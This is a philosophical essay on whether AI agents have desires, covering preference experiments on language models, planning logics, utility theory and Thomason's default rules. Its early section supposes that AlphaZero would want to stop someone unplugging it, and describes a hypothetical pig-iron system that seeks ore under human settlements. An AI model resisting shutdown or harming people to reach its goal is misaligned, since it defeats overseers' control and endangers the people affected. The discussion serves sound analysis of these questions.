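Jebari and Lundborg then ask how far an agent can extend its desires by deriving new ones from those it already has. They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it leads to a desire for salad when salad is nearby and for something else when it is not. The game-playing program AlphaZero desires to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It can derive from this a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but the desire to move the pawn could never give rise to the desire to win. They conclude that derived desires are never more productive than their sources. However good AlphaZero became at chess, it would not become a general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation, unless someone or something outside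 it supplied new desires.

The first step assumes that beliefs alone cannot lead to a desire, which Nagel disputes. It also does not easily account for some ordinary human desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to win for its own sake. He was not born with this desire, and he need not have derived it from another one. Jebari and Lundborg could say that it came from outside, perhaps from friends who took him to games. But if going to a game counts as an outside influence on Ben's desires, then looking out of the window is an outside influence on his beliefs, and the contrast between desires and beliefs is much less sharp.

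Jebari and Lundborg's reply about evolution raises the same difficulty. They explain how animals developed productive desires from ancestors that had none by saying that natural selection acted as a kind of external programmer. If so, a training procedure is an external programmer too. It could produce desires that no developer intended, and a system that kept training while in use could keep acquiring them. The argument would then rule out much less than it seemed to.

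The claim about productivity is also doubtful on their own definition of desire, which is the version of the motivational account that mentions beliefs. If AlphaZero is disposed to do *whatever* it believes will lead to a winning position, then once it learned that someone was about to unplug the computer, it should want to prevent this. The same desire would then direct behaviour outside chess. AlphaZero's behaviour may stay narrow because it has no beliefs about anything except chess and no other actions available to it.

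Jebari and Lundborg consider a similar objection, in which an automated lawnmower discovers that sticks impede it and decides to remove the tree they fall from. They answer that this reads too much into such machines. A robot vacuum cleaner does not want a clean room; it follows rules such as wandering at random and changing direction when it bumps into something. That is plausible for vacuum cleaners. But such a rule doesn't meet their definition of a desire, so the example shows that some machines have no desires to extend, not that a narrow desire stays narrow as the agent learns.

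They accept that a machine with a productive desire could become dangerous as its beliefs improved. Their example is a system whose only aim is to make pig iron from iron ore, and that learns there is ore under human settlements. They think nobody is likely to build such a system by mistake. But a user can give a language-model agent an aim this broad in one sentence.

### Whether language models have stable preferences

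A language-model agent pursues its current task because a user told it to. Several recent experiments test whether models also have preferences that nobody gave them on purpose.

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The full set contained 500 outcomes. They presented each pair in both orders, since models may favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a statistical model in which the value of each outcome *x* varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

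P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The larger language models matched this pattern more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". But the fire was hypothetical, and the models only had to give an answer. Consistent answers are not yet evidence of a desire, even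 in the thin sense, because a thin desire has to direct the agent towards an outcome.

It is also unclear how far the consistency extends. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers *A* to *B*, it should normally also prefer an improved version of *A* to *B*. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, which gave them 100 seven-step "ladders" after they discarded doubtful cases. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and counted the cases in which the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

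The smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. When the models could reason before answering, the figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The largest model was not the most coherent in either case. The test is strict, since a model fails if it chooses one step in ten of twenty trials and the next step up in nine. Language models also wrote and checked the ladders, so "better" partly means better by language models' standards.

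People can have conflicting desires, so incoherence alone doesn't show that a model has none. Someone torn between a quiet house and a lively neighbourhood may choose differently on different days. But if the house became quieter and nothing else changed, it would be strange for her to become less likely to choose it, since that change involves no conflict between her desires. When a model becomes less likely to choose an option that has improved in this way, this suggests that its answers don't come from a stable state favouring the outcome.

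Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models will work for what they say they prefer. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality or enacting a particular policy. Their rankings were highly consistent and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promises. The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the quality of the work could change at all.

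| First prompt, compared with second | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, compared with a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. It did not improve when the differences in preference were larger or when the models were allowed to reason before writing their essays. The effect of the effort instruction shows that the models were able to do better work.

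On the motivational account, this is evidence against the desires that the rankings seemed to reveal. Someone who wanted to save 1,000 lives, and believed that a better essay would save them, would be disposed to write a better one. The argument is weakest in assuming that belief, since a model might not believe that there is a sponsor or that its effort affects its chances. The harmful outcomes did affect the work, so the models did not simply ignore the promises, but training to avoid harmful requests could explain this even if the models did not believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that the models may lack the feelings that go with such preferences in people. Their experiment does little to support this, because the Weather Watchers would not write better essays either.

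In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had models carry out the tasks they chose, so the outcomes were not hypothetical. In one experiment, 20 models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even after the researchers controlled for output length. This pattern was stronger in more capable models. Developers are unlikely to have trained for it deliberately, since they often reward models for doing tedious work.

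In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model would typically choose its most preferred type of question over its least preferred 97% of the time. Nearly all the models preferred "leisure" questions to any other type. The researchers had created these by letting models write freely, then devising questions that would lead to similar text.

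These choices affect what the model does next, so they are better evidence of thin desires than answers about parrots and paintings. The leisure result is the least convincing. A model that tends to produce a certain kind of text will probably also tend to pick questions that call for it, and that tendency may be no more a desire than a tendency to stutter is. The result for tedious tasks is harder to explain this way, because both options call for the same kind of text. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose and deliberately leave open whether models are conscious or feel pleasure, so they do not claim to have found desires in the thick sense.

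Their findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. A model may have stable dispositions to do one task rather than another without being disposed to work towards distant outcomes that it ranks highly. Nadia's desire to own a flat is the second kind of disposition, and it keeps her saving through months of dull work.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue from the main theories of mind that some language agents already have beliefs and desires, and so might have lives that can go well or badly for them. In an abstract listed on PhilPeople, Butlin says it is not obvious that these systems are agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. If being disposed to pursue an outcome flexibly is enough for having a desire, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a good case, at least for the tasks that users set.

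A system's choices may pass every test for desire without the system having the kind of desire that wellbeing requires. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* starts from the observation that satisfying a compulsion does not seem to make anyone's life go better. Many philosophers who think that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants therefore count only genuine desires. If a genuine desire has to be connected with conscious experience, a system without consciousness has none.

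## Whether goals or a utility function can replace desires

Today's machines best fit the accounts of desire under which a goal can count as a desire, so a designer could reasonably conclude that an agent needs only goals. A decision theorist would go further and replace both goals and desires with a utility function.

A robot at a research station can deliver a parcel, recharge its battery or fetch a rock sample from across a river, but it has time for only one of these before dark. The only bridge is closed, so it can't fetch the sample. Does the robot gain anything by storing a desire for the sample anyway?

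### Goals without desires

Classical planning programs work without such desires. Their standard format, STRIPS, describes a problem by listing the facts that can be true or false, the facts true at the start, the available actions and the goals. Each action is defined by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends with every goal true. If the operator enters "parcel delivered" as the only goal, the program looks for a way to deliver the parcel, and nothing in it represents the sample as worth having.

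In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduce GOAL, a programming language that gives an agent one database of beliefs and another of goals. Rules link these beliefs and goals to actions. In their example, a user tells a shopping agent to buy two books. If the agent is on the bookseller's main page and has the goal of buying a book that is not yet in its basket, it may search for that book. By default, the agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved that goal.

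One argument for this kind of design is that a designer or user controls the agent's goals, so if the agent does something strange, the fault must lie in its beliefs, its rules or those goals. The design is also simple enough that de Boer and colleagues can prove the shopping program correct. A stored desire, by contrast, may not affect behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes desires from goals on this ground, since goals control behaviour. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) excludes a sunny day from an agent's goals because the agent cannot bring one about. If the bridge opens, the operator can simply give the robot a new goal.

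The operator would like all three errands done, but a planner that must achieve all three will find no plan. Planning researchers deal with this by adding *soft goals*, which are optional and have a numerical value. The best plan maximizes the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. Soft goals look very like desires, since the planner may have to leave some of them unsatisfied. But *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) proves that a planner can manage with ordinary goals and action costs.

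Their method adds a final stage to every plan and gives the planner a new compulsory goal for each soft goal. The planner can achieve the compulsory goal by "collecting" the soft goal, which carries no penalty but is possible only if the soft goal is true. Otherwise it must "forgo" the soft goal, with a penalty equal to that goal's value. The total penalty is therefore the combined value of the soft goals that the plan fails to achieve.

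Suppose that the parcel is worth 10, a full battery 6 and the sample 20, and that the actions needed cost 2, 1 and 3. Leaving aside the risk of failure, the converted problem gives these costs:

- deliver the parcel: 2 + 6 + 20 = 28
- recharge: 1 + 10 + 20 = 31
- fetch the sample, if the bridge is open: 3 + 10 + 6 = 19

In the original problem, these plans are worth 8, 5 and 17. Each plan's cost in the converted problem is 36 (the combined value of the three soft goals) minus the plan's original value. The lowest-cost plan in the converted problem is therefore always the most valuable plan in the original.

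The conversion also works well in practice. Keyder and Geffner applied it to 180 problems from an international planning competition. The best ordinary planner solved 78 of the converted problems, while the best planner designed for soft goals solved 71 of the originals. On another 110 problems, where plans did not have to be optimal, an ordinary planner found the best plan, or one equally good, almost nine times out of ten.

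This is a strong argument that soft goals need not be a separate kind of state. However, the conversion keeps the value of the sample as the cost of forgoing it, and a planner that had never been given the number 20 could not work it out.

### Where an agent's goals come from

According to Dignum and colleagues, most formal models leave out the step from desires to goals, and that step matters most when an agent has motives from several sources.

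In their example, a software agent has to buy one copy of a book as cheaply as possible, on a budget of $50, and ends up committed to three sellers. It has ordered the book from Amazon for $40, won an auction on eBay at $35 and promised to buy through a broker, who has found a copy for $28. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, failing to pay on eBay would damage the user's public reputation, and letting the broker down would cause only some hassle. The desire to save money favours the broker, since $28 plus Amazon's cancellation fee is still less than $40. The penalties favour paying Amazon, and a social norm that public commitments take priority favours paying for the eBay copy.

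If the agent settles on Amazon and stores only the goal "pay Amazon", it loses the information that the broker was cheaper. In the story, the agent persuades Amazon to waive the fee, then discovers that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, so it can cancel the bid. It buys through the broker and satisfies all its motives. These developments helped because the agent still had access to the considerations that had competed with its first choice.

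Leask points out in *GROVE* that desires may also be too general to act on, so an agent needs more specific goals to serve them. In Leask's example, a Mars rover on its way to collect some rocks notices another interesting one. The rover has a reason to consider the new rock if it has a general desire for interesting samples, but not if its only goals are to collect the rocks on its original list.

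Someone who favours goals alone can reply that the designer should give the rover a rule to adopt the goal of collecting any interesting rock it sees. GOAL has a built-in action for adopting a goal. This is a good reply when the designer can foresee the situations that will arise. But a designer who writes this rule assumes that such rocks are worth collecting, and unless the rover also has a record of how much they are worth, it cannot tell when to make an exception. A program that receives one task at a time has little use for such a record, but the shopping agent needs one because its motives conflict and change independently of one another.

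### Why the logic of goals does not suit desires

An agent could keep its desires in the same store as its goals and reason about both in the same way. The usual logics of goals do not allow this. Write G(p) for "the agent has the goal that p" and D(p) for "the agent desires that p". Logics of goals commonly include three principles:

- **Axiom D:** if G(p), then not G(not p). A robot with the goal of being in the lab at noon cannot also have the goal of not being there. (The name of the axiom has nothing to do with desire.)
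- **Axiom K:** if G(p) and G(if p then q), then G(q). Goals include whatever follows from them by way of other goals.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a truth of logic, then G(p). This is odd, since nobody tries to make it the case that it will either rain or not rain, but the standard way of interpreting these logics makes it hard to avoid.

Axiom D is wrong for desires because it forbids an agent to want both p and not p. Deleting it and keeping the other two principles may not be enough. Suppose the agent desires p and also desires q.

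1. "If p, then if q, then p and q" is a truth of logic. By necessitation, D(if p, then if q, then p and q).
2. The agent desires p, so by axiom K, D(if q, then p and q).
3. The agent desires q, so by axiom K again, D(p and q).

It makes sense to combine two goals into a single goal of achieving both. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner whose goals are to complete the Boston marathon and to avoid injury, and who should therefore plan to complete it without getting injured. Combining desires in this way is less satisfactory. Dignum and colleagues imagine someone who wants to spend time with his family and wants to finish a paper, but does not want to do both at once. They suggest that the wording may be the problem, since he probably does want *to have spent* time with his family and *to have finished* the paper.

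Rewording does not help when the desires contradict each other. If q is "not p", the derivation gives D(p and not p). In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so "if p and not p, then r" is a logical truth for any r, and necessitation and axiom K give D(r). A robot that wanted both to be in the lab at noon and not to be there would therefore want every proposition to be true, including that the lab burns down.

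The desires for the parcel and the sample do not contradict each other in this way, since a robot with more time could satisfy both. Some BDI logics, however, add a rule that an agent also has as a goal anything it believes its goals will lead to. If this rule held for desires, the robot would want *not* to have the sample, because it believes that delivering the parcel will leave no time to fetch the sample. It would then have contradictory desires, and by the same argument it would want everything. The rule is controversial even for goals, because it implies that someone who plans to have a tooth filled has the goal of being in pain.

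Dignum and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the collapse. A designer can use a separate desire operator for each context, such as home and work, so that axiom K never combines desires from different contexts. This doesn't help with conflicts within a context, such as the one between the parcel and the sample, which are both part of the robot's work. Thomason replaces ordinary implication with default rules, which allow exceptions. The simplest solution is to list the agent's desires explicitly, so that no other desires follow automatically. With a bare list, an agent could want tea and cake without wanting cake and tea, but the designer can prevent this by treating logically equivalent desires alike.

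Oddly, the logic Dignum and colleagues then sketch keeps both axiom K and necessitation for desires. They say a suitable interpretation of combined desires will avoid the problems, but they do not give the details.

GOAL avoids the collapse even though it has no desires. An agent's goals include the logical consequences of each single goal, except those it already believes to be true, but the language never combines two goals into one. The agent's goal database can therefore contain both p and not p. De Boer and colleagues have in mind goals that an agent can achieve one after the other, such as being at home and being at the cinema, but the language does not check that this is possible. An agent also does not automatically drop a goal that it comes to believe is unattainable. If goals have to be jointly consistent and believed achievable, some entries in the database are really desires.

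The logic is a good reason to have different rules for outcomes the agent has chosen and outcomes it has only stored. Whether the agent should store outcomes it hasn't chosen depends on what it can do with them.

### The case for a utility function

A utility function specifies how much risk the robot should take for the sample and what it should give up for it, which a list of desires does not. Suppose achieving nothing has a utility of 0 and having the sample has a utility of 20. If the operator is indifferent between a parcel delivered for certain and a 50% chance of the sample, the parcel is worth 10. If a full battery is as good as a 30% chance of the sample, it is worth 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

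Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, a utility function can represent the agent as always choosing the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The conditions are:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, it likes C at least as much as A.
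- **Continuity:** no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble, however small the risk of that outcome.
- **Independence:** when two gambles share a possible outcome with the same probability, the agent ignores it in comparing them.

A well-known argument for transitivity is that an agent whose preferences aren't transitive could lose money for nothing. Suppose that it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If it starts with A, it will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small fee to trade C for A, which leaves it with what it started with, minus the fee.

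A decision theorist can accept that agents have desires. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, we can understand a strong desire for an outcome as a high utility, and this can describe an agent well even if it has no precise numbers in its head. But the decision theorist denies that an agent needs a list of desires and a separate list of goals in addition to its utilities. Conflicting desires cause no trouble, because the parcel can be worth 10 and the sample 20 even if the robot cannot have both. Unattainable outcomes cause no trouble either, because the sample's utility is still 20 while the bridge is closed, even though the probability of getting it is zero.

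In Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, an agent with a utility function has preferences even about many acts it could never carry out. Savage treats an act as an assignment of an outcome to each way the world might be, and he assumes that the agent has preferences about all such assignments. Some of them are impossible to carry out, such as a stroll that leaves you miserable and wet whether or not it rains.

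The completeness condition is open to doubt. The encyclopedia's example is comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to the age of sixty. A person could want both without having a view about which is better. Many decision theorists accept that rational people can have such gaps, as long as they could fill them without breaking the other conditions. A robot still has to act, and its choice will look like a preference. But a designer who has to fill every gap with a number may invent comparisons that the users never made, whereas separate desires would leave the gaps visible.

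Some ways of putting utilities into a machine also limit what it can represent. Reinforcement learning commonly uses a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience. Abel and Ho report a proof that, in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of strategies into good and bad that no such reward can express. Suppose a robot comes to two forks in a tunnel, and its operator wants it to turn the same way at both. Left-left scores higher than left-right only if turning left at the second fork gets a higher reward than turning right, but right-right scores higher than right-left only if turning left there gets a lower one. A reward that depends only on the current fork and the current turn cannot meet both conditions. A utility function that evaluates the whole journey can, so the limit applies to a common implementation, not to utility functions in general.

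### Computation and fixed weights

As Rao and Georgeff feared for air traffic, conditions can change before an agent has finished calculating the best action. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, show how quickly the amount of calculation grows. They used a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores by reaching them. To find the best policy, a program has to consider every position of the agent with every arrangement of holes. In a grid with n squares on each side, this comes to

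n² × 2^(n²)

situations. A 4 × 4 grid has 1,048,576 of them, and a 7 × 7 grid has about 10¹⁶.

Simari and Parsons could not solve the larger grids exactly, so they tried approximations, such as an agent that considers only the three nearest holes. On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation did better than a BDI agent, even when the BDI agent needed no time to replan. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better when holes changed slowly and never did worse. Simari and Parsons call these results preliminary. The BDI agent's "desires" were only its possible routes to a hole, so its success on the larger grid is evidence for making a plan and following it, but not for storing desires that conflict or cannot be met.

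The decision theorist can answer that an agent need not calculate expected utilities. Another encyclopedia article, also called *Decision Theory*, explains that expected utility is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, and that rational agents need only act *as if* they maximised it. A BDI agent that does well on a large grid then succeeds by the decision theorist's own standard. This defends the theory well, but the decision theorist has to give up the claim that a utility function can replace the agent's other states. The designer still has to choose what the robot will store and compute, which could include a list of desires.

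Dignum and colleagues make a different objection. A single scale for all motives lets an agent distinguish slight preferences from strong ones, but the weights are fixed, and they should depend on the situation. For example, gaining $10 matters less to someone as their income rises, and keeping a promise matters more as they come to know and trust the other person.

This is a problem if each item has a fixed value, but not for every utility function. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, an extra $10 is worth about a hundred times as much to someone with $1,000 as to someone with $100,000, even though the function never changes. The robot's utility function could likewise give a full battery a value of 6 when the battery is half full and 30 when it is nearly flat. But this requires a more detailed description of each outcome. If a program that plans for every situation has to distinguish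 ten levels of charge, it has ten times as many situations to consider, so answering the objection about weights makes the objection about computation more serious.

Designers can also use desires, goals and utility functions together. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) describes a framework in which a robot derives goals from desires. Each utility function compares ways of satisfying a single desire. The utility functions do not determine how important each desire is relative to the others, so a designer can change those priorities without rewriting the functions.

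### Three designs for the robot

With the risk of failure included, the value of each option is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the outcome, minus the value lost by trying. The robot has a 90% chance of delivering the parcel and is certain to recharge if it tries. Its chance of fetching the sample is zero while the bridge is closed and 80% once it is open.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
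|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 0.9 × 10 − 2 | 7 |
| Recharge | 1 × 6 − 1 | 5 |
| Fetch the sample, bridge closed | 0 × 20 − 3 | −3 |
| Fetch the sample, bridge open | 0.8 × 20 − 3 | 13 |

While the bridge is closed, delivering the parcel is best. If the bridge opens just before the robot sets out, the robot should fetch the sample instead, even if the chance of success is only a little over 50%. At exactly 50%, fetching the sample is worth 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7, the same as delivering the parcel.

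A *goals-only agent* has the goal of delivering the parcel, because that was the best goal its operator could give it. When it learns that the bridge is open, it still delivers the parcel, because nothing connects this belief with anything it is trying to do. It does worse by 6 than it could have, unless the operator learns about the bridge and changes its goal in time.

A *utility maximiser* calculates the expected values again with the new probability and fetches the sample.

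An *agent with stored desires* has a list of the three outcomes and what each is worth. At first it sets the sample aside as unattainable and adopts the parcel as its goal. When it learns that the bridge is open, it considers the sample again, compares 13 with 7 and changes its goal. This may take less computation than the utility maximiser needs, because the designer can link the desire for the sample to the belief that the bridge is closed, so that the agent needs to compare its options only when that belief changes. But without the values, the agent could not decide whether to switch. And if it deleted every desire that became impossible, as the agent does in Rao and Georgeff's 1995 loop, it would deliver the parcel, like the goals-only agent.

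### Desires or any record of value

The utility maximiser and the agent with stored desires make the same choice because both still have the sample's value of 20. A more sophisticated goals-only agent could have it too. In Keyder and Geffner's converted problem, opening the bridge makes available a plan that costs 19 instead of 28, so a planner that ran again would choose to fetch the sample. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), a goal consists of a set of requirements and a value. For example, running a hospital requires medics, water and medicines and is worth 25, while organising a camp for survivors is worth 18.

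The record need not contain numbers. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) derives desires, goals and intentions from ranked lists of acceptable outcomes. On Saturday, Alice would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, then to watch a film at home. John is away, so she intends to visit her parents. Visiting John stays at the top of her list, so if she learned that he was back, she would intend to visit him instead. Ranked lists are quick to process, but they don't represent risk. A robot that ranked the sample above the parcel, and treated the sample as available whenever the bridge was open, would go for the sample even if the chance of success were 1%.

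If a desire is any state that favours an outcome, even one that the agent cannot now achieve, then all these records contain desires. The robot benefits from having one, so the case for goals alone fails in its simplest form, where the agent stores only what it is currently pursuing. But the example does not support adding desires as a separate kind of state to an agent that already has soft goals with values or a utility function. That would need another justification, such as saving computation or leaving open comparisons that nobody has made.

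Even a simple record is not always worth keeping. Leask suggests that a sophisticated rover might abandon its desire for a rock that turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, because the rover can never collect it. If a flood has carried away the only bridge and nobody will rebuild it, the robot has no practical use for its desire for the sample. If there is a 10% chance that the bridge will open before the robot leaves, remembering what the sample is worth gains the robot 0.6 on average, a tenth of the difference between 13 and 7. If storing the desire and checking on the bridge would lose it more than that, or if the operator would send the new goal anyway, the robot does better with the parcel as its only goal.

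## Desires that cannot be realised

The robot's desire for the rock sample was unattainable only while the bridge was closed, but some desires can never be satisfied. How an agent should treat a desire it cannot satisfy depends partly on the obstacle.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Some outcomes are *out of reach for now*. Nadia can't go to Patagonia this winter because her employer has refused her leave, but her employer might reconsider.

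Other outcomes are possible but *not up to the agent*. Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, mentions wanting a particular actor or athlete to win a competition. The athlete may well win, but a spectator has no control over it. Milligan lists desires about the past, the distant future and events on other planets. If you hope that your brother caught his train this morning, nothing you do now can affect whether he did.

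Finally, some outcomes are *logically impossible*, like pi being a rational number. No event could satisfy a desire for one of these, so there is nothing to wait for.

An agent can be wrong about which kind of obstacle it faces. For centuries, mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. They could have this as a goal because they believed it was possible. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it was impossible. Anyone who understands the proof can no longer have the construction as a goal, though they can still wish it were possible.

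### Whether people can want what they believe impossible

Aristotle thinks people can wish for the impossible but cannot choose it. It makes sense to wish for immortality, but someone who claimed to have chosen it would seem silly. We choose only what we think we could bring about by our own efforts, and Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". His distinction between wish and choice is close to the one between desires and goals.

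The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to rule out such wishes. People who believe that immortality is impossible don't normally try to get it, so perhaps they don't really want it. But someone can want a thing without showing this sign. The encyclopedia describes Janet, who craves a mango when she has run out of them but isn't willing to go shopping. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, also explains that Anscombe is concerned only with wanting that leads to action, not with "fruitless yearnings". If so, she and Aristotle do not disagree about such wishes.

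According to the blog post *On Desire 2018 Part 20* (2018), Döring and Eker, who defend the motivational account of desire, exclude wishes because they hold that a state is not a desire if it assigns value to something that intentional action cannot change. The blogger counts wishes as desires but compares the dispute to the one about whether Pluto is a planet. Astronomers can reclassify Pluto without discovering anything new about it. Similarly, a designer who agrees with Döring and Eker that wishes are not desires still has to decide whether an agent should store them.

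Desires that cannot be realised would be easier to leave out if they were all idle. Milligan accepts that some may be, as when someone says "wouldn't it be fun if…" without wanting anything. He calls a desire *helpless* if we can do nothing to satisfy it. A helpless desire is also *whimsical* if we don't value its object for its own sake and don't think a good life requires it. Someone who desperately wants a loved one back from the dead has a helpless desire, but not a whimsical one.

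Milligan argues that even a whimsical desire can be serious because of its connection to something else. Suppose your friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. You have no interest in the planet, but you want your friend to be right. If you understand the paper, you therefore want the substance to be water. You can't make it water, and you may not be disposed to do anything about it. Milligan concludes that we can desire, in the full sense, anything we can make sense of. Döring and Eker could reply that you only *hope* the substance is water, but your hope is as sincere as your concern for your friend.

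### Beliefs and desires as default rules

An agent that keeps desires it cannot satisfy has to prevent them from distorting its beliefs and plans. Thomason shows how it could do this in the planning logic he first published in 2000.

The logic uses *default rules*, which let an agent draw a conclusion unless something else it accepts contradicts it. Thomason asks his daughter to turn off the porch light, so he has reason to believe that it is off. But the light was on when he last saw it, so he also has reason to believe that it is on. He decides that it is off because his daughter is fairly reliable. An *extension* is, roughly, a set of conclusions that an agent can reach by applying its rules until it can apply no more without contradicting itself. When rules conflict, there may be more than one extension.

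Thomason represents desires as default rules too. If A is true, a belief rule from A to C gives the agent a reason to believe C, and a desire rule from A to C gives it a reason to want C. Both kinds of rule add their conclusions to the same extension, which describes a future that the agent would like and that its beliefs allow. The outcomes that desire rules add are the agent's candidate goals.

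This makes wishful thinking a serious danger, as one of Thomason's hiking examples shows. The hiker has three rules:

- **Belief:** it will rain.
- **Belief:** if it rains, I will get wet.
- **Desire:** if it rains, I will not get wet.

If the logic treated both kinds of rule alike, there would be two extensions. It rains in both, but the hiker gets wet in one and stays dry in the other because she wants to.

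Thomason avoids this by giving belief rules priority. An agent can apply a desire rule from A to C only if:

- A follows from the conclusions it has drawn so far;
- the extension it is building does not imply that C is false; and
- no belief rules whose conditions it has already established would together imply that C is false.

The hiker first concludes that it will rain. Her second belief rule then implies that she will get wet, so she can't apply the desire rule. The only extension is the one in which she gets wet. Beliefs have priority even when they are uncertain. The forecast may be wrong, but the hiker's dislike of getting wet is no evidence that it is. She keeps the desire rule and could apply it tomorrow if she found a waterproof jacket and no longer believed that rain would make her wet.

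Priority is not enough in another of Thomason's examples, where someone wants decaffeinated coffee and has no beliefs about whether any is available:

- **Desire:** I will have decaf.
- **Belief:** if I have decaf, decaf is available.

No belief rule implies that the agent won't have decaf, so the agent applies the desire rule and adds "I will have decaf". This satisfies the condition of the belief rule, and the agent concludes that decaf is available. The belief rule is sensible, since nobody can have decaf where there is none. The mistake is to infer what the café stocks from a premise that only a desire supports. Giving beliefs priority cannot prevent this, because priority only settles conflicts, and the agent has no belief that conflicts with its desire.

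According to Thomason, the extension correctly describes the best outcome consistent with the agent's beliefs, but it does not specify how the agent can achieve that outcome.

### The planning filter

Thomason's solution is to make the agent check that its plan would produce what it wants:

1. The agent builds an extension from its beliefs and desires, as before.
2. It adds a plan, which specifies a number of steps and an action for each one. Together, the extension and the plan make a candidate.
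3. It sets its desire rules aside and works out what follows from its beliefs and the planned actions alone.
4. It keeps the candidate only if everything in it also follows in this way.

Suppose the candidate plan is to order decaf, which works only if decaf is available. Once the agent sets its desire aside, it has no reason to believe that decaf is available, so it can't conclude that ordering will work, and the candidate fails. But if the agent believes that the café has coffee, and that a café with coffee will have decaf, it can conclude that ordering will work, and the candidate passes.

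The filter also removes plans to do nothing and hope for the best. Thomason imagines being away from home, believing his umbrella is at home and wanting to have it in an hour. Without a way to rule out wishful thinking, waiting an hour would count as a plan for getting the umbrella.

| What the agent concludes | Do its beliefs contradict this? | Does it follow from beliefs and planned actions? | Result |
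|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain, but I will stay dry | Yes | No | Ruled out by the priority of beliefs |
| I will have decaf, so the café must have some | No | No | Ruled out by the planning filter |
| The café has coffee, so it has decaf, and I will get some by ordering it | No | Yes | Kept |

The filter is very strict because it requires an agent to prove in advance that its plan will succeed. An agent that doesn't know whether a café has decaf therefore can't go in and ask, even though asking would be reasonable. Thomason acknowledges that an agent with incomplete information may have few plans or none. He suggests adding actions that gather information, using probabilities, or letting the agent try something when failure would do no harm.

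The definitions have a worse consequence for an agent with several desires, because one desire that it is unsure it can satisfy prevents it from planning for any of them. Suppose that the agent also wants a seat by the window and can get it by walking over and sitting down. None of its beliefs conflicts with either desire, so its extension and every candidate include both the seat and the decaf. No candidate passes the filter, because the agent can't show that it will get decaf, so it has no plan for getting the seat either. If it had believed that it would not get decaf, this belief would have blocked the desire for decaf, and it could have planned for the seat.

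Thomason does not seem to intend this. He says that a desire that the blocks on a table already be in a certain position has no effect on planning. But under his definitions, such a desire would also leave the agent with no plans, unless its beliefs settled where the blocks were. One repair would be to let the agent set aside any desire that no plan can be shown to satisfy, then build a new extension from the others. Thomason does something similar in another example, when he finds that a holiday will cost too much and decides to visit fewer places.

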